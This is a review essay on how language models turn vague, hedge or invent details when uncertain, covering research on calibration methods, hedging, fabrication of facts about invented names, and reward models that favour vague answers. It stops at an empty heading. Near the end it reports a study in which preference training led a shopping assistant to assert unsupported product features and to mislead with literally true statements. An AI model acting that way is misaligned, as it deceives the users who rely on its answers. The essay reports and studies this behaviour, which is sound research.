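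The counts are rough because Wikidata covers only people whom someone thought worth an entry. Goren and colleagues had an AI agent with web access make its own estimates for 500 claims. The resulting information scores were within 0.05 of the Wikidata scores only about half the time, though the two correlated fairly well (0.75). That is probably good enough for comparing methods over thousands of claims, but not for judging a single sentence. The measure also doesn't account for what the reader wanted to know, so an exact date of birth scores highly even if the question was about someone's career.

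Raising the threshold normally lowers both risk and coverage. The area under the curve of risk against coverage summarises how much error remains across the range of coverage, so a smaller area is better. Goren and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, two of OpenAI's open-weight models and two Qwen3 models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They compared Selective Abstraction, which weakens claims below the threshold, with simply deleting those claims. Selective Abstraction gave a smaller area for all five models on both benchmarks, by an average of 20.68% for biographies and 13.24% for the other questions. The largest improvement, 35.61%, was for GPT-5.2's biographies.

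Most of Selective Abstraction's benefit over deletion seems to come from letting the model weaken a claim at all, rather than from the ladder. When Goren and colleagues had the models reword each doubtful claim freely, without a ladder, the results were much closer. Selective Abstraction was better by 7% to 8% on average, and very slightly worse for one model's biographies.

The fact-checker may also favor weaker claims. It marks a claim as unsupported if Wikipedia contradicts it or if it finds no evidence either way. A true but obscure detail can therefore count as an error until the model replaces it with something broad enough for Wikipedia to cover. Some of the fall in risk may come from claims becoming easier to check rather than from fewer of them being false.

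### An answer as a set of possibilities

Conformal Linguistic Calibration starts from the idea, described earlier, that a less precise claim leaves more possibilities open. Jiang and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for short answers, with a guarantee about how often the answers are wrong.

The researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answer each question 100 times, and grouped answers that meant the same thing. The method starts with a set containing only the most common answer, then adds other answers to form larger and larger sets. GPT-4o writes a claim to describe each set. For example, a model asked for the largest city in the United States might answer Los Angeles, New York and Chicago on different attempts. The description "a coastal city" fits the first two but excludes Chicago.

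The method adds answers to each set by similarity. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often, because neighbouring years are easier to describe in one phrase. In a small check, the descriptions fit the intended sets fairly well. An annotator picked out the answers that each description allowed, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91.

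The guarantee comes from choosing how many of the 100 samples a set must cover. On questions with known answers, Jiang and colleagues test each possible number from 1 to 100. They accept a number only if the results give strong enough evidence that the error rate stays below a chosen limit ε. For an accepted setting, the guarantee is:

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

If ε is 40% and α is 5%, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than 40% of answers to similar questions will be wrong. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any one answer. It also depends on new questions resembling those used to choose the setting.

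An answer may have to become much less specific before it is true. On a test question about where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model's most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong. A broader answer, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. Only the next description, which dropped "central or eastern", was correct.

With this method, the small Llama model was more accurate than GPT-4o, which scores 38.2%, on a set of difficult factual questions called SimpleQA. This is weak evidence about which model knows more, because the graders accepted coarser answers from Llama, while GPT-4o was not falling back on such answers. Comparing the method with abstention is more useful, since both used the same 100 samples and withheld comparable amounts. The method had a clear advantage over abstention on SimpleQA and still answered every question.

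Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama to weaken claims directly, because sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. The trained versions wrote biographies with higher factual precision and followed a requested level of confidence, from "guess" to "certain", more closely than the original model did. The researchers scored only claims that passed the CORE filter, to avoid rewarding trivial ones.

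### Training a model to commit to less

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train such models to consider doubtful ideas in the reasoning but leave most of them out of the answer, a method they call calibration-aware generation.

To make the training examples, Luo and colleagues collected models' reasoning on about 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum. An automatic checker split each step of the reasoning into claims and compared them with search results. It labelled a step "reliable" if the share of supported claims reached a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise. The researchers then instructed GPT-5 to rewrite each answer so that it depended on the reliable steps, softening or omitting anything that relied on unreliable ones and stating the reliable content without hedging. They trained the models to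 write both the labelled reasoning and the more cautious answer, and gave some of the smaller models a second round of training guided by a larger one.

When Luo and colleagues switched labels from "unreliable" to "reliable", the models wrote longer answers, and they wrote shorter ones after the reverse switch. For Qwen3-14B, training raised average factual precision over five benchmarks from 62.7% to 72.5%. Recall, which compares the number of supported claims with an expected number, fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%, although the answers became 61% shorter. Much of the missing text was presumably false or unnecessary. But recall stops rising once an answer reaches the expected number of claims, so it would not detect the loss of true details beyond that number.

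### How large a retreat the uncertainty requires

A colleague who knows an economist's full date of birth but says only "1958" is withholding something. A reader who doesn't notice that the day is missing may also think the question has been fully answered. A less specific answer is therefore honest only if it is no vaguer than the speaker's uncertainty requires and the reader can tell that detail is missing.

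How specific an answer should be depends on both the model's uncertainty and how much error the reader will accept. Goren and colleagues asked a model why a friend might not have replied for three days after a small argument. The original answer suggested that the friend was upset, unsure how to respond, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 90, it became "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". The answer became vague because the threshold was too strict for a question that calls for plausible suggestions, not because the model's uncertainty had increased.

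Selective Abstraction comes closest to making an answer only as vague as necessary, since it keeps the most specific version of each claim that passes the confidence threshold. It works only as well as the model's confidence ratings. In biographies by gpt-oss-120b, a true claim was rated higher than a false one in about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The method will therefore make some true claims vaguer and leave some false ones unchanged.

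Both errors can occur in one text. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 69.77% of the claims lacked support. At a threshold of 75, "August 4 1899" became "the 1890s", but the biography still stated that Cukor died on 11 August 1993. He died in January 1983. A threshold of 98 removed that date and cut the unsupported share to 16.67%, but only 17.92% of the information survived. One of the remaining sentences was "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." A stronger model has fewer errors to remove, so its answers may lose more correct information. For GPT-5.2, AI judges usually preferred the original answers.

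DRAG is also meant to give the most informative answer consistent with its samples, but a single stray sample can make that answer less specific. If four samples give 1958 and one gives 1961, they have only an approximate date in common. Taking more samples, or sampling with more randomness, tends to make the answer coarser even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The specific answers that DRAG lost on PaLM 2-M suggest that it sometimes makes answers coarser than they should be.

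Conformal Linguistic Calibration handles stray answers better, because the set has to cover only a chosen share of the samples. If 90 of 100 samples agree and the chosen share is 80%, the answer stays specific. The guarantee limits errors but not vagueness, so a system that always gave an empty answer would satisfy it. But accuracy in the experiments stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that the answers were not much vaguer than the chosen error limit required. Asking the model to rewrite its answer until it was confident enough did worse, and easily produced claims with little information. On this evidence, Conformal Linguistic Calibration meets the condition on size fairly well on average, though not for every question.

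Calibration-aware generation has the weakest claim to meeting this standard, because it can remove too much or too little. It labels each reasoning step as a whole, and the rewriting instructions allow GPT-5 to omit doubtful content even when a weaker version would have been safe. The best threshold was around 0.4 to 0.5, so a step could count as reliable with half or more of its claims unsupported, and under the instructions, GPT-5 then had to treat that step as fully correct. After training, Qwen3-14B's factual precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to only 48.4%.

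### Whether the reader can see it

Readers can often tell when a short answer lacks detail. Someone who asks for Bils's date of birth and gets "1958" can see that the day and month are missing. DRAG and Conformal Linguistic Calibration therefore partly meet the visibility condition when the question makes clear how much detail is needed. The question "Where was Litman born?" is less clear about this. A reader who gets "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" will notice the answer is odd, but can't see that the model's best guess was Kyiv or how widely its other guesses varied.

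Lost detail is harder to notice in long answers, because the reader usually didn't ask for any particular detail. The text produced by Selective Abstraction doesn't mark which claims the model weakened or removed. The model's instructions for the final step are even to leave out statements that are vague or carry little information, which makes the text read better but removes signs that claims were weakened. "The 1890s" might make a reader of Cukor's biography suspicious, but a missing film title would not. Goren and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend telling readers in high-stakes uses when the method has weakened an answer, but the method doesn't do this.

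In calibration-aware generation, the model writes reliability labels in its reasoning but not in its answer. A reader who sees only the answer gets a shorter, confident text with no sign of what the model doubted.

One objection is that expecting models to flag missing details asks more of them than of people. People don't add "but I don't know the day" every time they mention a year, and a biography with fifty such notes would be unreadable. That is a good reason not to flag every missing detail, but a weaker reason to say nothing when the reader asked for that detail or when a biography has lost most of its content. Listeners can also usually ask a person what they meant, or judge from experience how much that person is likely to know.

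All four methods already produce the information needed for a useful note. Selective Abstraction has the original claim, the weaker one and the model's confidence in both. DRAG and Conformal Linguistic Calibration have the conflicting samples, and calibration-aware generation has its labels. The note can avoid the unclear hedges that imprecise answers were supposed to replace. For example, "Bils was born in 1958, but I don't know the day or month" makes clear which part the model is sure of.

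## Whether models turn vague when they do not know

A third view is that models usually invent details when they don't know something, rather than answer vaguely, so vague answers don't often hide missing knowledge. For example, a model that doesn't know where Allan Peiper was born would be more likely to name the wrong state than to say "Australia". Yona and colleagues' results fit this view, since PaLM 2 seldom gave less specific answers in ordinary use.

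### Real names and invented ones

In August 2026, Srinivas and colleagues tested whether models become less specific when a name is unfamiliar. They used Wikidata facts from eight relations for which each subject has only one correct answer: where a person was born or died, where a company was founded or has its headquarters, which network first aired a programme, who owns a product, what genre a musician plays, and what position an athlete plays.

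A language model, Gemma 4 31B, turned each fact into an unfinished sentence. The shortest version for Peiper was "Allan Peiper was born in". Longer versions added a sentence or more about his career, but left out clues such as "Australian". Gemma also wrote ten generic endings for each sentence, including "his hometown" and "a region in his country". It then invented subjects to replace the real ones, giving Peiper's replacements similar Australian-sounding names.

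The models tested were from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Pythia's developers trained it only on the Pile, a public collection of text, so anyone can check how often a name appeared in its training data. Srinivas and colleagues sampled 1,000 names for each relation, half real and half invented. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

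To become vague only about subjects it does not know, a model needs some internal sign that a subject is unfamiliar. The researchers looked for one by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes while processing text. They measured each probe by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real name than to a randomly chosen invented one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes scored above 0.9.

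Another probe used the model's state just before the model completed the sentence to predict whether the ending would be specific or generic. It did no better than chance in the early layers but did well in the later ones. The researchers tested this only on the models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, because another language model had to judge every ending.

The larger models therefore contained both kinds of information but didn't combine them. They overwhelmingly wrote specific endings, whether the subject was real or invented. These endings were often right for real subjects but nearly always fabricated for invented ones, since an invented cyclist, for example, has no correct birthplace.

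A model might give a wrong specific ending instead of a correct generic one because it writes one word at a time. Once it has begun a place name, it can't go back and write "a region in his country" instead. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues gave the models complete endings and measured the probability the models assigned to each. The larger models still gave wrong specific endings a higher probability than correct generic ones. This preference grew with model size and the amount of context.

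The smallest models instead favoured the generic endings. Srinivas and colleagues suggest this is because small models can't store rare names well, while generic phrases consist of common words. This partly supports the idea that ignorance leads to vagueness, but their explanation is about how much a model can store overall, not how it reacts to a particular unfamiliar name.

The results show that Pythia stays specific, but they are less clear about why. "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown" is true, but people hardly ever write such a sentence, so a model trained to predict text should give it a low probability even if it has a good internal record of which facts it hasn't learned. The probes are also limited because they detect only whether a name is familiar, and a model could have seen Peiper's name hundreds of times without learning where he was born.

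Pythia is also an old family of models that continue text and have had no preference training. Developers can train an assistant to say "I don't know", but nobody did this for Pythia.

### What assistants do with unfamiliar subjects

Newer models trained to follow instructions differ widely in how they handle things they can't know about. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names to create 62,411 that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and an event called "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models questions such as what a term means or when an event took place, and counted a hallucination whenever a model didn't abstain.

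Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain on 73.3% of questions, compared with 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are broadly similar in size, so size alone doesn't explain the tendency to invent. Across the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the whole benchmark, the failure rate was 16.2% for questions about whether an invented term existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant. However, models that abstained more on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

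PhantomBench shows that some assistants rarely admit ignorance, but it can't show whether their answers are vague. It counts the answer that entermolecule chemistry is "a branch of science" as a failure, just as it counts a full account of the field's founder and first laboratory.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their grader had separate labels for answers that were correct at a different level of detail and for answers that made no attempt or couldn't be checked. They report that such answers were rare, at less than 5%. The strongest models still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, so most of their failures must have been plainly wrong answers.

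However, the test left little room for vagueness, because the questions specified the level of detail required and the models were instructed to give only a short answer. For 46% of the facts, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had at least one question on which every attempt counted as neither right nor wrong, compared with 5% for Gemini 3 Pro. This is consistent with weaker models being vague more often, as the smallest Pythia models were. But these figures also include refusals and answers that nobody could check, so they don't show how many answers were vague.

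### Whether hedges mark the wrong answers

A model could also signal ignorance by hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether models hedge more when they are wrong. It tested five models with openly available weights: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

Each model received 142 factual questions in two forms with the same correct answer. One form was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", and the other left out whom or what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers but didn't ask how sure the model was, so any hedging was unprompted.

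Two of the researchers then sorted the wording of the answers. They counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" in the same category as plain statements. An answer they called unhedged could therefore contain a weak hedge.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Hedges still carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The trouble is that hedges were uncommon. The percentages imply roughly these numbers of answers:

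| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |

A reader who distrusted only the hedged answers would catch 128 errors and miss 390, and would also doubt 72 correct answers. The wording of an answer predicted whether it was wrong with an AUROC of 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

When questions were incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the models hedged only slightly more of their wrong answers (27.3%, compared with 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. They stated which person or thing they had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 5.7% of attempted answers.

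The study has some weaknesses. It covers five models at one setting, with reasoning turned off or set to the lowest level, and its request for concise answers may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, but excluding them didn't change the overall pattern. The researchers also had to correct 247 labels after finding that they had mostly marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. Both had made this mistake, so their close agreement didn't reveal it. They measured hedging but not specificity, so the results don't show whether the wrong answers were also vague.

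The weak result for hedges might be misleading if models use them consistently but differently from people. A model might write "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", and a reader who learned this could still use the word to judge the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a particular hedge.

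The averages for different hedges were close together and shifted from one kind of question to another. For GPT-5, the average for a hedge differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, on new questions from the same set, and by 0.26 on questions from a different set. Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of this stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the agreement between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn a little from whether a model hedges, but less from which hedge it uses.

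Models' internal probabilities can be more informative than their wording. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how widely a model spread its probability over the possible first tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer. In 16 open models, this spread predicted errors on English questions with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85. The models and questions differ from those in Sadi's study, so the comparison is rough, but this result and the Pythia probes both suggest that models contain signs of uncertainty that their answers don't show. Preference training may be part of the reason, since reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

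### Vague answers from models that know more

A model can also be vague about something it knows. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, for which a model may answer "the United States" although it can also produce "Hawaii" or the name of the hospital. They suggest that the broad answer comes first because "Barack Obama" appears near "United States" in training text more often than near "Kapiolani Medical Center for Women & Children".

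The method assumes that models often have a better answer than the one they give. The researchers didn't count how often this happens. Their evidence is that models gave more informative answers after a change of instructions or further training.

Changing the instructions is the simpler test, because asking for detail doesn't give the model any new facts. Cohen and colleagues asked models to give the most informative answer they could, and not to answer if they didn't know. On a set of questions that Yona and colleagues had built with correct answers at several levels of detail, Llama 3.1 8B's informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 56.8.

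For the training, they collected 3,000 questions, each with correct answers arranged by how informative they were. They first had the model answer each question. If the answer was correct but not the most informative, they trained the model on an answer one level better. If it was wrong, they trained the model to say that it didn't know. They then trained it again to prefer answers with a higher reward:

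- 1 ÷ √j for a correct answer at level j, where level 1 is the most informative
- 0 for abstaining
- −1 for a wrong answer

For Obama's birthplace, with three levels of detail, the correct hospital scores 1, Honolulu 0.71 and the United States 0.58. Answering "the United States" therefore still scores much higher than naming the wrong hospital. After both stages, the informativeness score of Llama 3.1 8B reached 64.2.

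These gains are weaker evidence of hidden detail than they first appear, because accuracy on the same questions also rose, from 61.1% to 71.2% with the new instructions and to 74.8% after training. Wrong answers earn no credit for informativeness, so the score can rise because more answers are correct, even if the correct ones are no more specific. Training may also have made some answers too long. In a sample of 200 mistakes by trained models, 13% were answers that had become much longer. Cohen and colleagues think the models may have learned to treat length as a sign of information.

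Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence that models store facts they don't produce. They gave each model the opening of a Wikipedia passage, stopping just before the fact they were testing. One passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, named three of its founders and ended with "along with bassist", and the model had to supply the name Bobby Paterson. In another version, a question replaced the unfinished sentence. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either version.

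To count as knowing the fact, a model also had to answer ordinary questions about it without the passage. The questions asked for the band's bassist and for the bassist's band, each in two wordings. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts when they answered without reasoning, and 11% to 12% when they could reason. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

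These facts come from an encyclopedia that the models very probably saw in training, so the proportion stored may be lower for other subjects. The surrounding text may also help a model work out an answer it hadn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that were hard to guess. The results show that a model can fail to produce a detail it has stored. But most of the failures were wrong answers, so the results don't show how often a model gives a vague answer in place of a detail it could recall.

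A broad answer by itself is poor evidence of what a model knows. Models that lack a fact often invent one instead of answering vaguely, and a model that gives a broad answer may be able to give a narrower one.

### Diagnosing a vague answer

Further questions can help explain a single vague answer. The procedure below combines tests that researchers have used separately. The tester needs to know the right answer, and should start a new conversation for each attempt so that earlier replies don't influence later ones.

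If someone asks "Where is the cyclist Allan Peiper from?" and a model replies "Australia", the model may not know the state, may know it but have left it out, or may reasonably have taken the question to be about his country.

The tester first asks for the specific fact: "In which Australian state was the cyclist Allan Peiper born? If you don't know, say so." The answer "Victoria" suggests the model had the detail available, but it could be a lucky guess. "I don't know" reveals the gap but doesn't show whether the fact is absent or only hard to recall. A wrong state shows the model will invent an answer when pressed for detail.

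The tester then asks the same question several more times, with the model's usual randomness turned on. If the model names different states, it can't reliably recall the right one. If it gives the same wrong state every time, it may have learned something false. Calderon and colleagues used eight attempts per question, which is enough to get a stable average over thousands of facts but not to be certain about any one of them. A model that is right half the time has about a 14% chance of giving the correct answer at most twice in eight attempts.

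A model can also answer consistently when it knows nothing about the subject. If it has learned nothing about Peiper, it might always say "Victoria" because many Australians come from there. To check for this, the tester can ask the same question about several Australian cyclists with invented names, like those in the Pythia study. If the model says "Victoria" for most of them too, its answer about Peiper is weak evidence that it knows anything about him.

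Next, the tester offers a choice between Victoria, Queensland, New South Wales and South Australia, changing the order each time. A model that can't name the state unaided but regularly picks the right one probably has some stored knowledge of it. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference. When they reversed their questions, models had more trouble producing the answers but were generally no worse at picking them from a list.

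Giving the start of the answer is another way to prompt recall. When Sok and colleagues supplied the first token of the right answer, models corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers with more than one token. But a cue can give the answer away, as "V" would in Peiper's case, because Victoria is the only Australian state that begins with it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, so the information in the cue doesn't explain the whole effect.

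Finally, the tester supplies the missing context. If the original question was unclear, the tester says what the answer is for: "I'm sorting riders by the state they were born in. Where is the cyclist Allan Peiper from?" If the model now says "Victoria", the original question was probably underspecified. If it still says "Australia" but names Victoria whenever someone asks directly for the state, it is leaving out a detail it can produce. The model is withholding knowledge only in the sense that it didn't offer it, and the test can't show any intention to hide it.

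Unclear requests also affect tasks other than answering factual questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a puzzle task in which a model had to place pieces by following instructions. Each step towards vaguer instructions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 21 points. Newer models more often placed no piece. A tester who doesn't check whether a request is clear could mistake the effect of a poor request for a lack of ability.

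If recall seems to be the problem, one test is to give the model a passage about Peiper that stops just before his birthplace and mentions no Victorian towns. If the model answers correctly only with the passage, that suggests it has stored the fact but struggles to recall it. Letting the model reason before it answers is another way to test this.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Names the state when asked for it, and also once the original question says what it is for | The question was underspecified |
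| Names the state when asked for it, but stays vague even when the original question makes the need clear | The model left out a detail it knows |
| Fails when asked directly, but picks the right choice or succeeds after the passage | The fact is stored but hard to recall |
| Gives varying states, chooses no better than chance, and gains nothing from the passage | The knowledge is probably absent |
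| Repeats the same wrong state | The model learned something false, or has a favourite guess |

To continue the example with invented results, suppose that in eight attempts the model names Queensland three times, New South Wales twice and Victoria twice, and once answers that it doesn't know. It can't recall the state reliably. But given four options, it picks Victoria for Peiper seven times out of eight, and for made-up cyclists only twice out of eight. After a passage about Peiper's career, it completes the sentence with "Victoria" six times out of eight.

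The most likely explanation is that the model has stored the state but usually can't recall it. If so, "Australia" was a fair answer to the original question, and more reliable than any state the model would have named. If the question had asked for the state, an answer of "Australia" should also have made clear that the model couldn't name the state.

If the model had picked Victoria only twice in eight attempts with four options, as chance would predict, and the passage hadn't helped, the tester could have concluded that the model probably lacked the knowledge, but not with certainty. Another wording or a longer passage might still have prompted the right answer.

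## Whether preference training rewards vague answers

If a model can name Peiper's home state but still answers "Australia", its training may be the reason. People may rate a broad answer highly without learning much from it, and preference training would then encourage such answers.

### How raters could teach a model to be vague

One proposed explanation is that vague answers contain fewer errors for raters to notice. Suppose a specific answer and a vague one each make five claims, and a rater notices half of all errors. If each claim in the specific answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the rater notices at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each claim in the vague answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, that chance is about 2.5%. Over thousands of comparisons, noticed errors would make vague answers lose less often than specific ones, and a reward model trained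 on those comparisons could learn to treat vagueness as a sign of quality.

Preference training rewards vague answers only if raters mind errors more than missing detail. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that raters mark down both answers that admit uncertainty and answers that give minimal information. If so, a short, vague answer such as "Australia" would gain little from being unlikely to be wrong. The answers most likely to benefit would be longer ones that mention many topics but say little specific about any of them.

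### Comparing vague and specific answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour vague answers. They suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. The test used 100 questions about research on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. People had written 78, and the researchers generated the other 22. Scientific questions call for detail, so a preference for vague answers to them would be a clear fault.

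GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it as a broad overview, and then rewrote the overview to be more concrete. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. The instructions asked for roughly equal lengths. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

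Four reward models scored the pairs, and three general models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged them directly. Three of the researchers also judged every pair independently, because the questions required expertise, and the majority decided. From these judgements they calculated two figures:

skew = pairs where the model favours the vague answer ÷ all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the model disagrees with the human majority ÷ all pairs

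Miscalibration here means disagreement with people, not a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

The reward models moderately favoured vague answers, choosing the vaguer one about 61% of the time (the skew), well above the rate for the human judges. They disagreed with the judges more than 50% of the time (the miscalibration). A coin toss would give about 50% on both measures, so the models were worse than chance at predicting the judges' choices. A high skew doesn't always mean that models disagree with people. The reward models favoured answers with more list-like structure 89.5% of the time, but miscalibration was only about 15% because people usually liked those answers too. Vagueness was also among the features on which the three general models differed most from people.

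The 61% comes from 100 questions, so it could easily be off by ten points in either direction. The human judges were researchers who had set out to study vagueness as a fault, and they could probably recognise the rewritten overviews. Their judgements were consistent, since they agreed with one another more on vagueness (85.7%) than the paid raters did on any other feature, but ordinary users might have liked the overviews more.

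### Where the preference comes from

If raters accidentally taught reward models to favour vagueness, vague answers should win more often in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Vagueness correlated with people's choices about as much in the training data as in the new test, where human judges favoured vague answers much less than the models did. This suggests that the original raters had no strong liking for vague answers either.

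Across all five features in the study (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People were slightly less likely to choose answers with these features, while the reward model tended to choose them. The averages don't show how strong the effect is for vagueness alone.

Some of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may instead be a preference for lists. The same models strongly favoured structured answers, and the instructions for making an answer vague didn't rule out headings. In the example that the researchers print from their test, the vague answer is a series of headed points, from "Data Utilization" to "Ongoing Challenges", while the specific one is continuous prose.

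A larger problem is that the two answers differed in how many topics they covered as well as in how specific they were. The instructions for the vague version called for a wider range of aspects without much detail, while those for the specific version called for more depth on the most relevant one. The examples below separate coverage from specificity.

| | One topic | Several topics |
|---|---|---|
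| Specific | "Exercise reduces visceral fat." | "Exercise reduces visceral fat, lowers resting heart rate and increases bone density." |
| Vague | "Exercise helps with weight." | "Exercise helps with weight, the heart and the bones." |

The study roughly compared the top left of this table with the bottom right. A reward model that favours the bottom right might be rewarding vagueness, or rewarding coverage despite the vagueness. One test question was about how researchers had studied a certain problem, and someone asking that could reasonably want an overview.

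The broad answer may contain no less information. Ten independent claims worth 2 bits each carry 20 bits, as much as two claims worth 10 bits each. A cleaner test would keep the topics the same and weaken each claim, as Goren and colleagues did when, for example, they changed "Warsaw" to "Poland" and then to "Europe". If reward models still scored the weaker version higher, broader coverage couldn't explain the higher score.

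The confound doesn't justify the reward models' preferences, since experts who saw the same pairs often thought the extra breadth wasn't worth the lost depth. But it leaves open whether the models were rewarding vagueness itself.

### Correcting the preference with counter-examples

The preference for vague answers was fairly easy to reduce, whatever its source. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer as a broad overview. They then used 1,000 of these counter-examples to train the reward models to score the vague rewrite below the answer that people had chosen.

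When they did this for each of the five features, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The largest improvement was for vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 points and skew by about 30. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Miscalibration rose slightly for lists and flattery because the correction overshot, though these increases could be due to chance.

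The improvement on vagueness may be partly specific to the test. GPT-4o wrote the counter-examples with the same instructions it had used for the test answers, so the reward models may have learned to recognise its style of overview and might still favour answers that are vague in other ways. The researchers also didn't use the corrected reward models to train an assistant, so it is unknown whether the correction would make an assistant's answers more specific.

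### A shopping assistant trained to please

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did examine trained assistants. They compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after preference training that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Their title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They looked for four forms of it:

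- empty rhetoric, which is fluent but adds no substance
- weasel words, such as "may" or "many experts say", which avoid a firm statement
- paltering, or misleading people with statements that are literally true
- unverified claims, which are confident but lack evidence

Empty rhetoric overlaps with generic answers, and weasel words overlap with hedges.

In the main task, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks the assistant which of them have a certain feature. The assistant also sees a list of features for each product, which may be incomplete. The researchers varied what the list for the cheapest product showed. It could confirm the feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. When it was unspecified, Llama 3 8B's replies changed as follows:

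| Assistant's claim about the unspecified feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Unknown or uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |

Training mostly replaced admissions of ignorance with definite claims. Even when the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the share of replies claiming otherwise rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

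Training seemed to distort the model's claims about the products more than its beliefs about them. Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether each product had the feature, and measured its belief by the probability it gave to "yes". Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this belief and what the model tells the customer. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training, so the model's claims depended less on what it appeared to believe.

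Vague wording also became more common. As judged by OpenAI's o3-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%, while paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. Meanwhile, the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

One exchange comes close to masking. A customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the lists for two of the three televisions didn't give the screen type. Before training, Llama 2 7B pointed this out. Afterwards it replied that the two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". The customer could easily take this as a yes, though it doesn't state whether either screen is OLED.

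### How far to trust the labels

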